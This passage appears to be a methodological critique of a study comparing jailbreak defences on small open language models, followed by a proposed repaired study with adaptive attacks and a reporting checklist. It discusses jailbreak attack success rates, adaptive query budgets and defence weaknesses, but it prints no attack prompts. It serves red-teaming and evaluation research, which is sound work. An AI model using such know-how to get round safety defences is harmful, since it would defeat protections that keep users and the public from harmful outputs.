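This makes the self-reminder result hard to interpret. The drop in successes is unlikely to be chance on either model. Even if the reminder made as many safe outputs harmful as the totals allow, a paired test gives a p-value of about 0.04 on Mistral and 0.02 on Llama, before correcting for the eight comparisons. But the reminder tells the model to refuse. If it turned a confused reply into a standard refusal, the phrase judge would count one fewer success even though the reminder had prevented no harm.

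The similar reductions on the two models, 80% and 89%, are also doubtful, because the reminder that Xu and colleagues tested worked much better on Llama-3-8B than on Mistral-7B.

The claim that self-reminder is the best of the four defences is not yet supported, because paraphrasing did equally well on Llama and nobody measured how often the reminder makes a model refuse harmless requests. That rate can change a lot while security changes little. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) compared three models for one component of a defence for reasoning models. The attack success rate ranged from 9% to 14%, while the false positive rate ranged from 3.2% to 12.0%.

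The 0% false positive rates for the other three defences come from only ten harmless prompts, so the true rates could be as high as 26%. The figure is even less informative for the paraphrase defence, because rewriting a prompt can make the answer worse without counting as a block.

The evidence that paraphrasing harms Mistral is also weak. Attacks succeeded 12 times with the defence and ten times without it. Even if the defence added two successes and removed none, a split at least that uneven would occur half the time by chance. Niloy and Rahaman say the difference is too small to support a strong claim, but they still list strong dependence on the model among their contributions. The drop from nine successes to one on Llama is better evidence, but each model paraphrased its own prompts, so Llama may have refused to rewrite some of them. The advice to test a defence on the model it will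 protect is sound, but the larger tests by Xu and colleagues support it better than this study does.

With the keyword blacklist, three fewer attacks succeeded on Mistral and four fewer on Llama, which could be chance. The perplexity filter scores features such as special characters and mixed alphabets and doesn't measure how improbable a text is, so its result isn't evidence about true perplexity filters.

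Niloy and Rahaman measured latency in one sequential run. With self-reminder, average latency fell from 4.2 to 3.4 seconds on Mistral and from 3.1 to 2.4 seconds on Llama, although the defence only makes the prompt longer. They attribute this to run order and warm-up, but it could also be because refusals are shorter than answers. These measurements therefore cannot support their conclusion that self-reminder adds no consistent delay.

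*Capability-Routed Guard* points out a related problem: a weak defence can look fast because the attack succeeds early and ends. The paper reports times only for attacks that the defence stopped, which removes this distortion but doesn't show how long legitimate users wait.

### A repaired study

Generating the original 1,950 harmful-request outputs would take just over two hours at about four seconds each. A much larger study is therefore possible on similar hardware. The plan below keeps the seven models and tests every defence on all of them, so the choice of models does not depend on a judge.

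The six attack settings are plain requests, the four existing attacks, and one adaptive attack. The five defence settings are no defence and the four existing defences, with a true perplexity filter in place of the substitute. The adaptive attack gets ten search queries per request against each defended system and then submits one final prompt.

| Part | Calculation | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 7 models × 6 attack settings × 5 defence settings × 100 | 21,000 |
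| Harmless prompts | 7 models × 5 defence settings × 300 | 10,500 |
| Search queries for the adaptive attack | 7 models × 5 defence settings × 100 × 10 | 35,000 |
| Plain requests repeated without a defence | 7 models × 100 × 10 | 7,000 |
| Total | | 73,500 |

At four seconds per output, or seven with paraphrasing, generation would take about 93 hours on one machine. The estimate is rough because the times come from the 7B and 8B models, and Phi-4 would be slower. Running the attack's helper model and the judge would add more time. The adaptive search accounts for almost half of the outputs, so a team with less time could run it on fewer models and report that it did.

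The plain requests are repeated because Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unchanged request as many chances as the attack. Repeating them also shows how many labels change by chance. The adaptive attack's results should include the number of attempts, since more attempts give it more chances to succeed. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), an adaptive attack on claude-sonnet-4 succeeded in 11.9% of single queries, but on 44% of requests within 15 queries.

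The same 100 harmful requests should appear in every attack setting. Maple and colleagues used this paired design with 264 requests in the MLCommons benchmark. The unsafe rate was 11.1% when they asked plainly and 18.7% under attack, and the difference can't come from one set of requests being easier, since both sets were the same. Chao and colleagues' *JailbreakBench* offers 100 ready-made requests, but a Stanford catalogue of evaluations now lists it as saturated. Using 50 of those and 50 new ones would allow some comparison with older work and show whether models handle the public requests better.

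The 300 harmless prompts could include 100 ordinary tasks with answers that a program can score, 100 questions that only look dangerous, and 100 harmless requests written in the style of the four existing attacks. The last group matters for self-reminder because that defence tells the model to refuse harmful requests regardless of persona or encoding, and the model might respond by refusing anything in those formats. If a defence blocks none of the 300, its false positive rate on such a mix is probably below 1%.

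Before the main run, the team should fix the wording and threshold of each defence, the model versions, the server version, the temperature and the seeds. It should save complete replies and log every block by a filter. It should measure latency in a separate test on harmless prompts.

The judge should come from outside the seven models and receive the original request with the whole reply. One candidate is the compact judge that Huang and colleagues trained, which would need about 59 million tokens to judge the 21,000 main outputs and the 7,000 repeats.

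Two people should each label the same 50 outputs from each of the 35 pairs of model and defence setting, half flagged by the judge and half not. That makes 3,500 labels, or about 58 hours at one minute each. The team can then correct for the judge's errors on each pair separately. Maple and colleagues found from human labels that their automated judges tended to call safe replies unsafe. They also left one of their 12 attacks out of the numerical results because of a limitation in the evaluator. For the repaired study, the team should decide in advance how accurate the judge must be for an attack to stay in the results.

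### What the plan still cannot show

All seven models are small and open, and some are old, so the results would not apply to large hosted models. Seven is also too few to settle whether model size matters. A test of one combination of model, attack and defence on 100 paired requests can reliably detect a fall of about 14 percentage points if a quarter of the labels change, but it could easily miss smaller effects.

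A defence that survived the adaptive attack might still fail against a better attack or one with a larger budget. The plan leaves out multi-turn conversations, attacks that use a model's weights, and prompt injection against agents. It measures how severe the harm is only if the human labellers record that separately.

### A reporting table

Nguyen and colleagues list the minimum records that another team would need in order to check or repeat an evaluation. The table below draws on their list and adds items about defences and legitimate users.

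| Item to report | Why it matters | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software versions, settings and test date | Other teams need them to repeat the test | A model name without a version, or no temperature |
| The same harmful requests in every setting | An attack can look strong because its requests were easier | Only the number of prompts per attack |
| Plain requests, with as many attempts as the attack | They show what the attack adds | No "no attack" row, or one plain attempt beside an attack's best of ten |
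| What counts as success, and when the team decided | Counting partial answers can multiply the rate | One total for partial and complete answers |
| The judge's version, instructions and input | The same outputs can give very different rates | No mention of whether the judge saw the request and the whole reply |
| The judge's errors for each model and defence | A defence can change the wording without changing the harm | One accuracy figure taken from another study |
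| The attacker's access, number of queries and helper model | More attempts produce more successes | A success rate without a budget |
| An attack adapted to each defence | Fixed prompts show only whether known attacks work | The same saved prompts for every defence |
| How the team chose models for the defence tests | A faulty judge can choose the wrong ones | Fewer models for defences than for attacks, with no reason |
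| Outputs made safe and outputs made harmful, as counts | Small samples and backfire are easy to hide | Percentages that are all multiples of five, which suggests 20 prompts |
| Number and type of harmless prompts | A defence may block legitimate users | A false positive rate of 0% without a sample size, or a blank for the best defence |
| Quality of answers to harmless prompts | Rewriting can spoil an answer without blocking it | A false positive rate as the only measure of harm to users |
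| Time on harmless prompts, and the order of runs | Refusals and warm-up distort averages | A defence with an extra step that appears to save time |
| Repeated complete runs | Chance can change a ranking | Intervals that reflect only the choice of prompts |
| Complete outputs, including failed runs | Other teams can apply a different judge | Shortened replies, or totals that don't match the number of requests |
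| Which models and attacks the claims cover | A small sample may not represent others | "Language models" in the title, a few small models in the methods |
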